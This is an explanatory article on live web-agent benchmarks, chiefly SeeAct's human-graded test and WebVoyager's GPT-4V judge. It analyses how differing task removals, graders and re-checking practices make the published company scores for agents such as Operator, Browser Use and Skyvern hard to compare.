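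These results do not show that labels on screenshots are a bad idea in general. The WebVoyager agent relied on them and did well on live sites, although it also received the text of each labelled element.

### The live test

For the live test, Zheng and colleagues wrote a tool that turns the agent's chosen action into a click or keystroke in a browser. They rewrote tasks that had expired, for example by moving flight dates forward, and left out tasks that need a login. A person watched each attempt, blocked final submissions and other actions with real consequences, and then judged whether the agent had completed the task. Xue and colleagues describe this as the first human evaluation of Mind2Web tasks on live websites.

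The revised version of the paper reports results on 90 live tasks. The next table compares these results with two offline success rates, one that requires every step to match the recording and one that allows a single wrong step. All figures are percentages of whole tasks.

| Agent | Offline, no wrong step | Offline, one wrong step allowed | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL in MindAct | 4.4 | 24.4 | 8.9 |
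| GPT-4 in MindAct | 1.1 | 12.2 | 13.3 |
| SeeAct, textual choices | 3.3 | 12.2 | 37.8 |
| SeeAct, human grounding | 13.3 | 27.8 | 51.1 |

SeeAct with textual choices completed three of the 90 tasks by the strict offline count and 34 on the live sites. Part of the difference arises because agents can complete live tasks by paths other than the recorded one, and part probably because they can correct mistakes. For example, when a page rejected a phone number that GPT-4V had entered earlier, the model detected the error message and planned to fix the number before continuing. Offline tests don't test this ability, because every step starts from the recorded page.

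The offline test overestimated how well Flan-T5 XL would do on live websites. With one wrong step allowed, the model completed 22 tasks offline but only eight live. On a live site, an agent that clicks the wrong link has to continue from the wrong page. Flan-T5 XL was trained on cleaned recordings, so it had seen few examples of recovering from errors.

The offline test therefore scores agents too low when they take another good route, and too high when it doesn't show what happens after a real mistake. These errors offset each other to different degrees for different agents, so offline scores can't be converted to live ones at a fixed rate, and even the ranking of the agents can change.

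The ranking changed between the offline and live tests. Flan-T5 XL beat GPT-4 on offline steps in every split, by 11 to 21 points, but GPT-4 completed 12 live tasks and Flan-T5 XL completed eight. This reversal is weak evidence on its own because the live gap could easily be luck. The comparison with SeeAct is much stronger evidence. Allowing one error per task offline, Flan-T5 XL completed 22 tasks and SeeAct with textual choices completed 11, but on live websites SeeAct completed 34 and Flan-T5 XL completed eight.

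The test conditions differed slightly between the agents. SeeAct could press Enter and end an attempt, while MindAct was limited to Mind2Web's three operations, so a search box without a visible button could stop MindAct but not SeeAct. But the testers closed pop-up ads by hand, which mostly helped MindAct, because SeeAct can see an ad and propose to close it.

The sample is also small. By Miller's formula, a score of 37.8 percent on 90 tasks has a standard error of about 5.1 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 28 to 48 percent. This leaves considerable doubt about how far automatic grounding falls short of human grounding.

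### Fifty tasks or ninety

The paper that introduced WebVoyager, also from January 2024, uses a different number of tasks. It reports that WebVoyager had a success rate of 30 percent on "the 50 tasks used in SeeAct agent's online evaluation", against 26 percent for the best SeeAct agent that worked without human grounding.

The mismatch arose because the SeeAct paper's live test changed between versions. The first version used 50 tasks, and SeeAct with textual choices completed 26 percent of them, the figure that He and colleagues quote. The revised version used 90. On the 50 tasks, WebVoyager completed 15 and SeeAct 13, a difference too small to rank the two agents, since they ran on different days and different people graded them. SeeAct's later score of 37.8 percent doesn't show that it is better than WebVoyager, which scored 30 percent, because the task sets differ.

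The two versions also differ in what they suggest about offline scoring:

| Agent | First version, offline with one wrong step allowed | First version, live | Revised version, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL in MindAct | 20 | 18 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4 in MindAct | 18 | 20 | 13.3 |
| SeeAct, textual choices | 22 | 26 | 37.8 |
| SeeAct, human grounding | 58 | 50 | 51.1 |

With 90 tasks, the offline count that forgives one error was 16 points above the live result for Flan-T5 XL and 26 points below it for SeeAct with textual choices. On the first 50 tasks, it had come within eight points of the live result for every agent, so a reader in January 2024 could reasonably have taken it as an easier substitute for live testing.

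The first 50 tasks were also short. Annotators had needed two to four actions for 26 of them, and the published length ranges imply an average of at most 6.3 actions, against 7.3 for Mind2Web as a whole. Allowing one error is lenient in a three-step task, which may be why the first offline figure for human grounding, 58 percent, was about twice the later one of 27.8 percent.

### SeeAct as a baseline

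GPT-4V is long out of date, and these scores don't reflect what web agents can do now. Some later papers copied them. For example, *OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent* (2024) took its SeeAct baselines from the SeeAct paper and its MindAct baselines from the Mind2Web paper, so its comparison mixes results from 30 tasks per split with results from 50 tasks or from full splits.

Researchers kept SeeAct's live tool as a standard harness after its original scores became dated, because it can run with other models. It was one of the six agents that Xue and colleagues tested on Online-Mind2Web in 2025, and Kapoor and colleagues paired it with models up to GPT-5. In December 2025, *AgentBay* used it to check a new remote browser environment, and compared its results on 14 easy Online-Mind2Web tasks there with its results on a physical machine.

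## WebVoyager (2024): 643 tasks on 15 live websites

In the SeeAct live test, a person watched and graded every attempt. This was slow, and the test never grew beyond 90 tasks. In January 2024, the same month the first SeeAct results appeared, He and colleagues at Zhejiang University, Tencent AI Lab and Westlake University proposed having a model do the grading. They built a web agent, assembled a set of live tasks to test it on, and had GPT-4V judge the agent's screenshots.

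WebVoyager was originally the name of the agent, and the task set came to share it. The agent is now mainly of historical interest, but according to Xue and colleagues, the task set was still the most widely used live benchmark for web agents in 2025.

The paper has two main versions. The first had 300 tasks, 20 for each of 15 websites. The final version, which He and colleagues presented at a computational linguistics conference in August 2024, has 643 tasks, with at least 40 per site. Some figures that later papers quote, including those on the judge's reliability, come from the first 300 tasks.

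### The WebVoyager agent

The agent runs on GPT-4V. A script uses HTML element types to choose which elements get a numbered box on each screenshot. The agent performed better when all the boxes were black than when they were in several colours.

The model chooses among seven actions: click, type, scroll, wait, go back, jump to Google Search, and answer. The type action also clears the field first and presses Enter afterwards, so a search takes only one of the 15 steps allowed. The agent works in one browser tab. It cannot drag, so it has no direct way to move a price slider.

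WebVoyager lets the agent jump to Google Search and, out of respect for the site's rules, tells it to look for the information elsewhere if it encounters a CAPTCHA. An agent can therefore complete a task listed under one website without finding the answer there, so the benchmark tests web search as well as navigation.

### The websites

WebVoyager uses 15 popular sites that cover different parts of daily life. Twelve serve the general public: Amazon and Apple for shopping, Booking, Google Flights and Google Maps for travel, BBC News and ESPN for news and sport, Allrecipes for cooking, Coursera for courses, and Google Search, Wolfram Alpha and Cambridge Dictionary for looking things up. The other three are sites AI researchers often use, with arXiv for research papers, GitHub for code and Hugging Face for AI models.

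WebVoyager leaves out websites that require a login or a CAPTCHA, and states that this "does not impact the evaluation of effectiveness". That is fair for its own comparison, because all the systems it compares faced the same sites. But the exclusion removes most of what people do online under their own names, such as answering email, paying bills and returning orders. The remaining tasks mostly involve looking things up, and every attempt ends with a written answer.

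Sites can also add bot checks after a benchmark's release. By October 2026, Cambridge Dictionary showed a bot check on nearly every visit by the browser used in *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on teaching agents reusable skills.

### Writing the tasks

WebVoyager built its task set in three stages using self-instruct, a method in which a language model reads a few example tasks and writes more like them.

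1. They took tasks from Mind2Web as inspiration, and selected and rewrote some by hand for five sites: Google Flights, Google Maps, Google Search, Booking and Wolfram Alpha. These rewritten tasks were the first seeds.
2. They sampled seeds as examples and had GPT-4 Turbo write about 100 new tasks in 20 rounds. They checked each one by hand, rewrote it if necessary, and made sure that the website had the answer. The checked tasks became additional seeds, so that every site had some.
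3. They repeated the process with more varied examples, this time adding new tasks to the pool without checking them between rounds. Afterwards they checked that the tasks repeated each other little and that the answers were on the websites.

Here are three of the resulting tasks, for Amazon, Google Maps and Google Maps again:

- "Search for an Xbox Wireless controller with green color and rated above 4 stars."
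- "Plan a trip from Boston Logan Airport to North Station."
- "Search for locksmiths open now but not open 24 hours in Texas City."

Some tasks need very few steps. In one, the agent had to use Wolfram Alpha to find a simpler form of x⁵ − 20x⁴ + 163x³ − 676x² + 1424x − 1209. It typed the expression into the search field, scrolled down and correctly answered (x − 4)⁵ + 3(x − 4)³ + 7.

The Boston task doesn't specify whether the traveller wants to drive or take a train, and the agent gave a driving route of about eight minutes. The answer to the locksmith task depends on what time the agent looks. Akkil and colleagues later found many tasks that were ambiguous or tied to dates that had passed.

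The instructions to the model probably kept the tasks simple. With the benchmark, He and colleagues published a sample prompt for generating more tasks. In it, they tell the model that a task "should not require complicated web page operations" and warn against asking for much past information from sites such as BBC News, because finding it takes a lot of scrolling and page-turning. If the original prompt was similar, it helps explain why a simple program that searched Google and opened one result solved 51 percent of the tasks that Xue and colleagues sampled.

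### How far WebVoyager derives from Mind2Web

Xue and colleagues describe WebVoyager as "derived from the original Mind2Web benchmark", which is accurate for the first stage of the process but could suggest a closer link than there is.

People rewrote Mind2Web tasks for five of the 15 sites. Those five have about a third of the 643 tasks, so at most about a third were rewritten directly from Mind2Web. The true share is probably far smaller, because GPT-4 Turbo also wrote tasks for those sites. Mind2Web influenced the tasks for the other ten sites indirectly, because its tasks were among the examples GPT-4 Turbo read before writing the first tasks for them.

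WebVoyager uses none of Mind2Web's recorded actions, saved pages, splits or metrics. People wrote Mind2Web's tasks with ideas from a model, while a model wrote most of WebVoyager's tasks from ideas that people supplied.

An agent's score on one benchmark is weak evidence of its score on the other, because Mind2Web compares each step with one person's path on pages from 2023, while WebVoyager lets the agent take any route on the live site and checks the result. A system trained on Mind2Web's recordings has not seen the WebVoyager answers, but it may have practised similar requests on Booking or Google Flights.

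### Golden and possible answers

The team wrote a reference answer for every task and labelled it "golden" or "possible". A golden answer lists all the acceptable responses and should stay correct for a while. Of the first 300 tasks, 67 (22.3 percent) have golden answers.

The rest have only a possible answer, for one of three reasons. Some tasks are open-ended, such as summarising an article. Some have too many correct answers to list, such as finding recipes that meet a few conditions. Others have answers that change often, such as flight prices. In these cases the reference is one answer that was correct when the team ran its experiments.

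A program can't grade open-ended or time-sensitive tasks by comparing the agent's answer with a stored one. The agent might find a different salmon recipe that also has enough stars, which is correct, or repeat last month's fare, which is not. Some benchmarks avoid the problem by keeping only questions with fixed answers, but this excludes much of what people use the live web for. WebVoyager includes questions whose answers change and relies on graders who look at what the agent saw.

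### First results

Human graders passed 59.1 percent of the agent's attempts at the 643 tasks. A text-only version of the agent, which read the accessibility tree instead of screenshots, completed 40.1 percent. GPT-4 (All Tools), a late-2023 version of ChatGPT that could browse, read images and run code, completed 30.8 percent.

By Miller's formula, the standard error of the 59.1 percent is about 1.9 points, so the agent's lead over both is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-4 (All Tools) completed three tasks in ten, even though it mostly depended on pages that Bing fetched for it and could not open sites such as Amazon and Apple directly to click or sort.

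The next table gives the results by website for the first 300 tasks. Each cell is the number completed out of 20. People graded the first three systems' attempts, and the last column shows GPT-4V's verdicts on the same attempts as the column before it.

| Website | GPT-4 (All Tools) | Text-only agent | WebVoyager agent | WebVoyager agent, judged by GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 5 | 10 | 12 | 11 |
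| Amazon | 3 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Apple | 8 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| arXiv | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| BBC News | 2 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Booking | 5 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| Cambridge Dictionary | 6 | 13 | 12 | 16 |
| Coursera | 8 | 7 | 15 | 13 |
| ESPN | 8 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| GitHub | 9 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Google Flights | 2 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Google Maps | 13 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Google Search | 11 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| Hugging Face | 7 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
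| Wolfram Alpha | 8 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| All sites | 32.7% | 39.0% | 55.7% | 58.3% |

The agent's success rate ranges from 40 percent on Booking to 80 percent on Google Search. Screenshots helped most on Booking and Google Flights, where the text-only version completed one task out of 40 and the full agent completed 18. Both sites have calendars, which are easy to read in a screenshot but produce a lot of confusing text in the accessibility tree.

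Most of the other differences between sites are too small to interpret. With 20 tasks per site, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of 11 points. On Allrecipes and GitHub, for example, the full agent did slightly better than the text-only version on the first 300 tasks but slightly worse on the larger set, as judged by GPT-4V. *Agent-E* (Abuelsaad, Akkil and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the results for the larger set. On Booking, the full agent still led there, 32.6 percent to 2.3 percent.

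He and colleagues assigned a main cause to each of the 133 failures on the first set. In 59 of them (44.4 percent), the agent got stuck, most often by running out of steps while it scrolled back and forth or read irrelevant search results. In 24.8 percent, it misread the screen. Asked for a flight on January 22, it picked December 22 from the calendar and could not correct the mistake. Another 21.8 percent were answers that looked right but were wrong or incomplete, such as giving the number of quizzes in one module of a course instead of the whole course. In the last 9 percent, the agent broke the format of its instructions or gave up early even though it had noted that the task was unfinished.

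If all 59 stuck attempts had succeeded with more steps, the score would have been 75.3 percent instead of 55.7. The real effect of the step limit must be smaller, because many of those attempts would have kept scrolling. But later agents had limits as high as OpenAI's 200 steps, which may explain part of their lead over the 2024 figures.

### GPT-4V as the judge

An expert needs about a minute to grade one attempt. In the WebVoyager paper, three people graded each attempt on the first 300 tasks and settled their differences by discussion. With three graders per attempt, a single run of all 643 tasks would take about 32 hours of expert work, and a developer improving an agent needs many runs.

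WebVoyager uses GPT-4V as an automatic judge. The prompt contains the task, the agent's final answer and the last k screenshots of the attempt, and asks the model to explain its reasoning and end with a verdict of success or failure. The prompt leaves out the reference answers, so the model has to judge the final answer from the screenshots.

The prompt includes rules for doubtful cases. If a task has two parts and the agent completes only one, the attempt fails. The judge should trust a screenshot that contradicts the answer, but believe the answer if it contains something that no screenshot shows.

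This last rule is risky because it can lead the judge to accept an invented answer. The risk is smaller when the judge can see the whole attempt, as it could with the WebVoyager agent, which was limited to 15 steps. WebVoyager's published evaluation script sends the judge up to 15 screenshots. If an agent takes 60 steps, the judge sees only the last quarter of the attempt and has to trust the agent's account of anything it found earlier.

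The team compared the judge's verdicts with the verdicts the human graders agreed on. The first four columns of this table come from the paper. The last two are calculated from those figures and count the attempts, out of 300, on which the judge and the graders disagreed.

| Screenshots given to the judge | Success rate by the judge | Agreement with people | Kappa | Passed by the judge only | Passed by people only |
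|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last one | 47.7% | 75.3% | 0.51 | 25 | 49 |
| Last two | 55.3% | 79.7% | 0.59 | 30 | 31 |
| Last three | 54.3% | 81.3% | 0.62 | 26 | 30 |
| All | 58.3% | 85.3% | 0.70 | 26 | 18 |

The last two columns follow from the others. In the bottom row, an agreement rate of 85.3 percent means 44 disagreements. The judge passed 175 attempts and the people passed 167, so the judge must have passed 26 attempts that the people failed and failed 18 that the people passed.

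When the judge saw all the screenshots instead of one, the number of good attempts it failed fell from 49 to 18. The number of attempts it passed that people had rejected barely changed, from 25 to 26.

Kappa (κ) corrects the agreement rate for chance. Two graders who each pass a little over half of the attempts will agree on about half of them even if they decide at random. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

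κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. People passed 55.7 percent of the attempts and the judge passed 58.3 percent, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.557 × 0.583 + 0.443 × 0.417, or about 0.51. The observed agreement was 0.853, so kappa is (0.853 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.70.

Before their discussion, the three human graders had also agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.70, using a version of the measure for more than two graders. He et al. concluded that GPT-4V was on a par with human graders and could serve as a reliable evaluator.

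The two kappas are not directly comparable, however, because the human one measures agreement between individual graders, while the judge's measures agreement with a verdict that three graders reached together. A fair comparison would use how often a single grader matches that joint verdict. A kappa of 0.70 among the graders implies that any two of them agreed on about 85 percent of the attempts, so the three split two to one on roughly 22 percent. If the majority always won the discussion, each grader matched the final verdict about 93 percent of the time. The judge matched it 85 percent of the time, so it made about twice as many errors as a single grader would.

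Those errors varied by site. On Cambridge Dictionary and on Hugging Face, the judge passed four more attempts out of 20 than people did, which raised the agent's score on each site by 20 points. Across all sites, wrong passes and wrong failures mostly cancelled out, so the overall score was off by 2.6 points.

Whether the judge's errors raise or lower an agent's score depends on how good the agent is. The judge passed about 20 percent of the attempts that human evaluators had marked as failures, and failed about 11 percent of those they had marked as successes. If these rates held for other agents, one that truly completed 30 percent of the tasks would score about 40, and one that completed 90 percent would score about 82. The judge would therefore understate the gap between weak and strong agents.

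The error rates can't be used to correct scores, though, because they changed even for the same agent. The judge scored it higher than people did on the first 300 tasks (58.3 percent to 55.7) but lower on the full 643 (57.1 percent to 59.1).

### The same runs under three judges

He and colleagues also tested how much the score depends on the judge model. They had two other models grade the same runs on the 643 tasks. The agent scored 57.1 percent with GPT-4V as the judge, and 55.1 and 63.0 percent with the other two.

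The agent's actions were identical in all three cases, so luck and website changes can't explain the spread. The most lenient judge passed about 51 more attempts than the strictest. A new agent that scores six points above WebVoyager's 57.1 might therefore be better, or might just have had a more lenient judge.

Papers can also mix human and automatic grading. Abuelsaad and colleagues had five people grade Agent-E, a text-based web agent from the company Emergence AI, which completed 73.2 percent of the tasks. They reported a 16-point lead over the WebVoyager agent, based on its GPT-4V score of 57.1 percent. Against its human-graded score of 59.1 percent, the lead is 14 points. Agent-E is well ahead either way, but if the scores had been closer, the choice of baseline could have changed which agent ranked higher.

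Nobody can repeat the original grading exactly, because OpenAI has retired the version of GPT-4V that the team used. *Back to Basics* and *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) both use GPT-4o instead. *Back to Basics* keeps the original prompts and also grades from the last 15 screenshots. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes an agent from the French firm H Company, takes a majority vote of three GPT-4o verdicts, each based on the last five screenshots.

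### Why developers adopted it

WebVoyager was easy to use. Its tasks, reference answers, agent code and judging script are on GitHub under a licence that allows commercial use. Each task is a short text with the name of a website, so a developer can give it to any agent that can open a browser, whatever inputs and actions the agent uses. A sandbox test such as WebArena requires the developer to host copies of several websites, and SeeAct's live test required a person at the screen. With WebVoyager, a developer needed only a browser and an OpenAI account, and had to update the dates in the Booking and Google Flights tasks by hand.

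WebVoyager also let agents work as they would for a customer. Abuelsaad and colleagues chose it for Agent-E because it had varied tasks on live websites that people recognise. Some alternatives covered a single kind of task, some ran on custom-built sites much simpler than real ones, and Mind2Web's saved pages limited the agent to a fixed route. Companies could also explain a score on Amazon, Booking and Google Flights to customers more easily than a step success rate on saved pages.

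The same openness let each developer choose the judge, the step limit, the new dates and the tasks to leave out. *Surfer 2*, for example, covers 590 of the 643 tasks and runs the Google tasks on Bing to avoid being blocked.

Newer systems have surpassed the 2024 scores. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists a system from March 2026 at 98.5 percent and Surfer 2 at 97.1 percent.

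## WebVoyager in company releases, 2024 to January 2025

The WebVoyager agent completed 59.1 percent of the tasks in its own benchmark. By the end of January 2025, OpenAI, Google and several startups were advertising scores above 80 percent. Agents improved a great deal over that period, but each developer chose its own test details, so the published scores don't reliably show which agent was best.

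### From research papers to products

An early follow-up, *WILBUR* (Lutz and colleagues, April 2024), describes a text-only agent that can return to an earlier page after a mistake. The agent completed 53 percent of tasks, compared with 44.3 percent for the text-only WebVoyager agent under the GPT-4V judge. Wilbur scored 86 percent on Cambridge Dictionary but failed every Google Flights task. According to Akkil and colleagues, its automatic judge received only one screenshot per attempt. When He and colleagues gave their own judge one screenshot, it scored their agent eight points lower than human evaluators did, so Wilbur's score may also be too low.

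Agent-E followed in July, with a success rate of 73.2 percent. It uses one model to plan the task and another to carry out each part in the browser. Abuelsaad and colleagues kept all 643 tasks, moved expired dates forward by eight months and ran the agent from India, with one person grading each attempt. They also recorded whether the agent detected its own failures. It reported failure in 14.1 percent of all tasks and gave a wrong or incomplete result without detecting the error in 12.8 percent. On Booking, undetected failures made up 68.2 percent of attempts. A user would find these much worse than reported failures, but the success rate counts both the same way.

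In November 2024, the French firm H Company used WebVoyager to market its new agent, Runner H, reporting a score of 67 percent in *A Research Update*. Agent-E's published score was 73 percent, but H Company ran Agent-E itself and measured 61 percent. It also ran Computer Use, Anthropic's system for operating a desktop through screenshots, and measured 52 percent.

The two scores for Agent-E are 12 points apart, and each has a standard error of less than two points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. H Company ran the agents from the United States several months after the original test and used GPT-4o as the judge, with five screenshots per attempt. Any of these differences could have lowered the score. H Company also had an interest in its rivals doing badly. Even so, it tested all the agents at about the same time, from the same country and with the same judge, which makes its comparison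 fairer than one between Runner H's 67 percent and Agent-E's original 73.2 percent.

Google announced Project Mariner, a browsing agent that runs as a Chrome extension, in December 2024. In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Google DeepMind's head, Hassabis (2024), reported a WebVoyager score of 83.5 percent for Mariner "working as a single agent setup". Akkil and colleagues also list a score of 90.5 percent for Mariner with tree search, in which an agent explores several possible continuations and pursues the most promising. That score isn't comparable with the score of an agent that follows a single path, because tree search lets the agent look into alternatives before it commits to one. Google DeepMind's later product page, *Project Mariner*, has no WebVoyager score.

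Startups reported similar figures. Kura AI announced 87 percent, which it described as 14 points above the previous best, presumably Agent-E. Tessa's developers wrote in 2025 that their agent had reached 93 percent in December 2024, according to Y Combinator's *Tessa API*. If so, it was ahead of every other agent in this section, but OpenAI and the press did not include it in the comparisons they made a few weeks later.

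Browser Use, an open-source project, reported 89.1 percent with GPT-4o as the model. Zunic writes in *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent* that the team slightly changed the prompts, moved old dates forward by a year and removed 55 tasks. He says 586 tasks remained, although 643 minus 55 is 588. Browser Use (2024) created the repository for its evaluation code on December 15, 2024, and last changed it on January 16, 2025, so the work dates from about that month.

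The agent's success rates ranged from 80 percent on Booking to 100 percent on Hugging Face. It averaged 36.2 steps on Google Flights and 32.7 on Booking. On nine of the 15 sites, it averaged more than 15 steps, the limit for the WebVoyager agent.

The startup Skyvern reported 85.85 percent for version 2.0 of its agent, up from about 45 percent for version 1.0, which ran a single prompt in a loop. Version 2.0 added a planner, which breaks the task into smaller goals, and a validator, which checks whether the agent has met them. Skyvern ran the tests on cloud browsers because its customers would be using the cloud, and websites tend to trust a cloud server less than a developer's own computer. It published the record of every run so outsiders could check the verdicts.

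Skyvern removed only eight tasks, including one that asked when Apple's Vision Pro headset would be released, since it was already out by 2025. It also updated old dates. But Akkil and colleagues found that Skyvern had made many other tasks easier. For example, the original benchmark requires a chocolate chip cookie recipe with five stars, while Skyvern's version accepts 4.5. Zunic gives chocolate chip cookie recipes as an example of an impossible task, so Browser Use may have deleted the same task that Skyvern relaxed.

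The British startup Convergence reported that its agent Proxy scored 82 percent on 640 tasks, according to Akkil and colleagues, who cite an archived company announcement from January 2025. Press coverage a few weeks later gave 88 percent. The company may have tested a newer version in between, but neither source explains the difference.

### How the developers measured their scores

The table covers the eight agents for which at least part of the procedure is known. It uses the developers' accounts where they give the detail, and the audit by Akkil and colleagues for the rest.

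| Agent | Success rate | Tasks kept (of 643) | Grader | Re-checking by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur | 53% | 643 | automatic, one screenshot | none reported |
| Agent-E | 73.2% | 643, dates updated | one person per task | not needed |
| Runner H | 67% | not given | GPT-4o, five screenshots | none reported |
| Project Mariner | 83.5% (90.5% with tree search) | "obsolete" tasks removed, number not given | three people, majority vote | not needed |
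| Browser Use | 89.1% | 586 or 588, dates updated | automatic, with an "unknown" verdict | failures and unknowns only |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 85.85% | 635, some reworded | automatic | none reported |
| Proxy | 82% | 640 | automatic, 15 screenshots | every verdict |
| Operator | 87% | 608 | GPT-4o | none reported |

No two rows come from the same test. Wilbur and Agent-E used the same task list and both counted a CAPTCHA as a failure, but a model graded Wilbur and people graded Agent-E. The agents also ran from different locations, which most developers didn't report. Akkil and colleagues point out that ESPN shows or hides whole sports on its home page depending on the visitor's country, and that European visitors often have to deal with a cookie banner first.

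### Re-checking only the failures

Zunic acknowledges that the automatic judge was "not good". The Browser Use team therefore let it answer "unknown" when unsure, then reviewed by hand the attempts it had marked as unknown or failed, but not those it had passed.

This kind of review can raise a score or leave it unchanged, but it can't lower it. Suppose that of n attempts the automatic judge correctly passes T, wrongly passes P and wrongly fails F. Then

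judge's score = (T + P) / n

score after re-checking the failures = (T + P + F) / n

true success rate = (T + F) / n

The re-checked score is too high by P/n, the share of attempts that the judge wrongly passed. Before the review, the judge's wrong failures partly offset its wrong passes.

In the original WebVoyager paper, the GPT-4V judge correctly passed 149 of 300 attempts, wrongly passed 26 and wrongly failed 18. It gave the agent a score of 58.3 percent, while human graders put the true rate at 55.7 percent. Correctly re-checking only the failures would have raised the score to 193 out of 300, or 64.3 percent, and increased the error from 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points.

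The effect on Browser Use was probably smaller, because an agent that succeeds more often has fewer failures that the judge could pass by mistake. If its judge had wrongly passed one failed attempt in five, as GPT-4V did, a re-checked score of 89.1 percent would correspond to a true rate of about 86 percent. The judge's real error rate is unknown, since the team used a different judge with different prompts. Convergence avoided the problem by having people check all the judge's verdicts, which corrects both wrong passes and wrong failures.

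### Operator's 87 percent

OpenAI released Operator on January 23, 2025, and published a short technical note on how it had tested the underlying model, Computer-Using Agent. The audit by Akkil and colleagues lists Operator's grading method and number of removed tasks as unknown, but OpenAI gives both in the note.

OpenAI ran the agent in Operator's own browser rather than one driven by Playwright. Most harnesses have commands for opening an address and going back a page. Operator's model had neither, so it had to click the address bar and the back button.

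For WebVoyager, OpenAI gave the model each question from the benchmark "without any additional information". For WebArena, the sandbox test, its prompts included tips for each site, such as where to find the sales reports in a shop's management system, or that a certain menu allows only one choice at a time. The WebArena prompts also forbade the agent to ask the user questions. The WebVoyager prompts did not, and OpenAI had trained Operator to check with the user before sensitive steps. If it stopped to ask a question that nobody was there to answer, the attempt probably counted as a failure. If anything, the bare prompts make the 87 percent score more impressive.

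Operator had one attempt per task, so OpenAI couldn't pick the best of several. Each attempt could last up to 200 steps, more than 13 times the WebVoyager agent's limit. The sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies, was 0.6, so Operator would have passed a somewhat different set of tasks in a second run.

GPT-4o then judged the attempts with WebVoyager's automatic procedure. OpenAI doesn't report having people check any of the verdicts. It also doesn't report how many screenshots GPT-4o was given, which matters because an attempt can run to 200 steps.

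Finally, OpenAI removed 35 tasks it considered broken, without listing them. It also doesn't mention changing any dates, although Akkil and colleagues counted more than 75 tasks with fixed dates. Some of those tasks give no year and were still possible in January 2025. OpenAI must have changed the dates in the others, removed them or left them in even though no agent could complete them. OpenAI ends the note by warning that WebVoyager results may not be directly comparable.

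The warning appears in the technical note, while the launch announcement has a table that compares the scores directly. OpenAI describes Operator's 87 percent as a new state of the art, but the table also lists 87.0 percent as the previous best for a web agent. Operator leads the earlier systems that, like it, use only a screen, mouse and keyboard. The table gives their best score as 56.0 percent. It doesn't name the earlier systems, but both figures match Kura AI's announcement, in which Kura scored 87 percent and led Computer Use by 31 points.

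OpenAI was also modest about the score. It called most WebVoyager tasks relatively simple and pointed to WebArena, where Operator scored 58.1 percent, compared with 57.1 for the previous best web agent and 78.2 for people. Operator scored 29 points lower on WebArena than on WebVoyager, even with tips for each site, so it evidently had considerable room to improve. The table has no human score for WebVoyager, so it doesn't show how close 87 percent is to human performance.

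### Counting removed tasks as failures

Operator, Browser Use, Skyvern and Proxy all have a known number of removed tasks, which makes it possible to put their scores on a common base of 643. If s is the published success rate and k the number of tasks kept, the agent completed about s × k tasks. Counting every removed task as a failure gives

lowest possible score = s × k / 643

Operator's lowest possible score on all 643 tasks, counting every removed task as a failure, is 0.87 × 608 = 529 tasks, or 82.3 percent. Its highest possible score, counting them all as successes, is 564 tasks, or 87.7 percent. The calculation for Browser Use uses 588 kept tasks. With 586, its lowest possible score would be 81.2 percent.

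| Agent | Published score | Tasks completed | Removed tasks | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 89.1% | 524 | 55 | 81.5% | 90.0% |
| Operator | 87.0% | 529 | 35 | 82.3% | 87.7% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 85.85% | 545 | 8 | 84.8% | 86.0% |
| Proxy | 82% | 525 | 3 | 81.6% | 82.1% |

Counting removed tasks as failures moves Browser Use from first place to last, nearly tied with Proxy, and Skyvern from third to first. Proxy's position depends on which of its two reported scores is right. If the correct score is 88 percent on 640 tasks, its lowest possible score would be 87.6 percent and it would lead the table.

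The new order isn't correct either. Many of the removed tasks were impossible. If all 35 of OpenAI's were, a perfect agent could score only 94.6 percent on the full set, and counting those tasks as failures would lower Operator's score only because the benchmark is old. Other removed tasks were possible but hard. Akkil and colleagues judge that this is true of many of the 55 that Browser Use called impossible, and its agent might have completed some of them. Browser Use would have needed to complete 21 of the 55 to match Skyvern's total of 545.

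*Back to Basics*, a 2026 paper, reports one agent's scores on both a reduced set of 536 tasks and the full set of 643. The agent completed 69.2 percent of the reduced set, or about 371 tasks. Counting the 107 removed tasks as failures would give 57.7 percent, but in the full run the judge accepted 17 of them, which brought the score to 60.3 percent. Removing tasks had therefore raised this agent's score by almost nine points, while counting them all as failures would have lowered it by less than three. Other agents might have passed more of the removed tasks, because some were impossible only on the team's own network.

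The lowest possible score is also reliable only if the developer judged the remaining tasks correctly and left them unchanged. Neither assumption is safe for these four agents. Browser Use probably counted some failed tasks as passes, and Skyvern had made some tasks easier, so either agent could score below the figure in the table on the original 643 tasks. A proper correction would use one judge to compare the agents on the tasks that all four kept, but this requires the result for every task, and OpenAI published only the total.

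The evidence for progress since mid-2024 is firmer. Even if all removed tasks are counted as failures, the four agents score at least eight points above Agent-E's 73.2 percent on the full set. Agent-E completed 27.3 percent of the Booking tasks and 35.7 percent of the Google Flights tasks, while Browser Use reported 80 and 95 percent half a year later. Lenient grading and a few missing tasks are unlikely to explain gains that large.

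### How the press ranked the agents

Coverage usually reported the percentages without explaining how they were obtained. 9to5Google repeated Google's sentence about Mariner's "state-of-the-art result of 83.5%" almost word for word. A caption in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Operator and Computer-Using Agent bring autonomous AI agents closer to reality* compares Operator's 87 percent with the "up to 90.5 percent" that Mariner had achieved, but omits that the higher figure came from tree search. The *Mariner* entry in the AI Agent Index, a reference catalogue hosted by MIT, also lists 90.5 percent without mentioning tree search.

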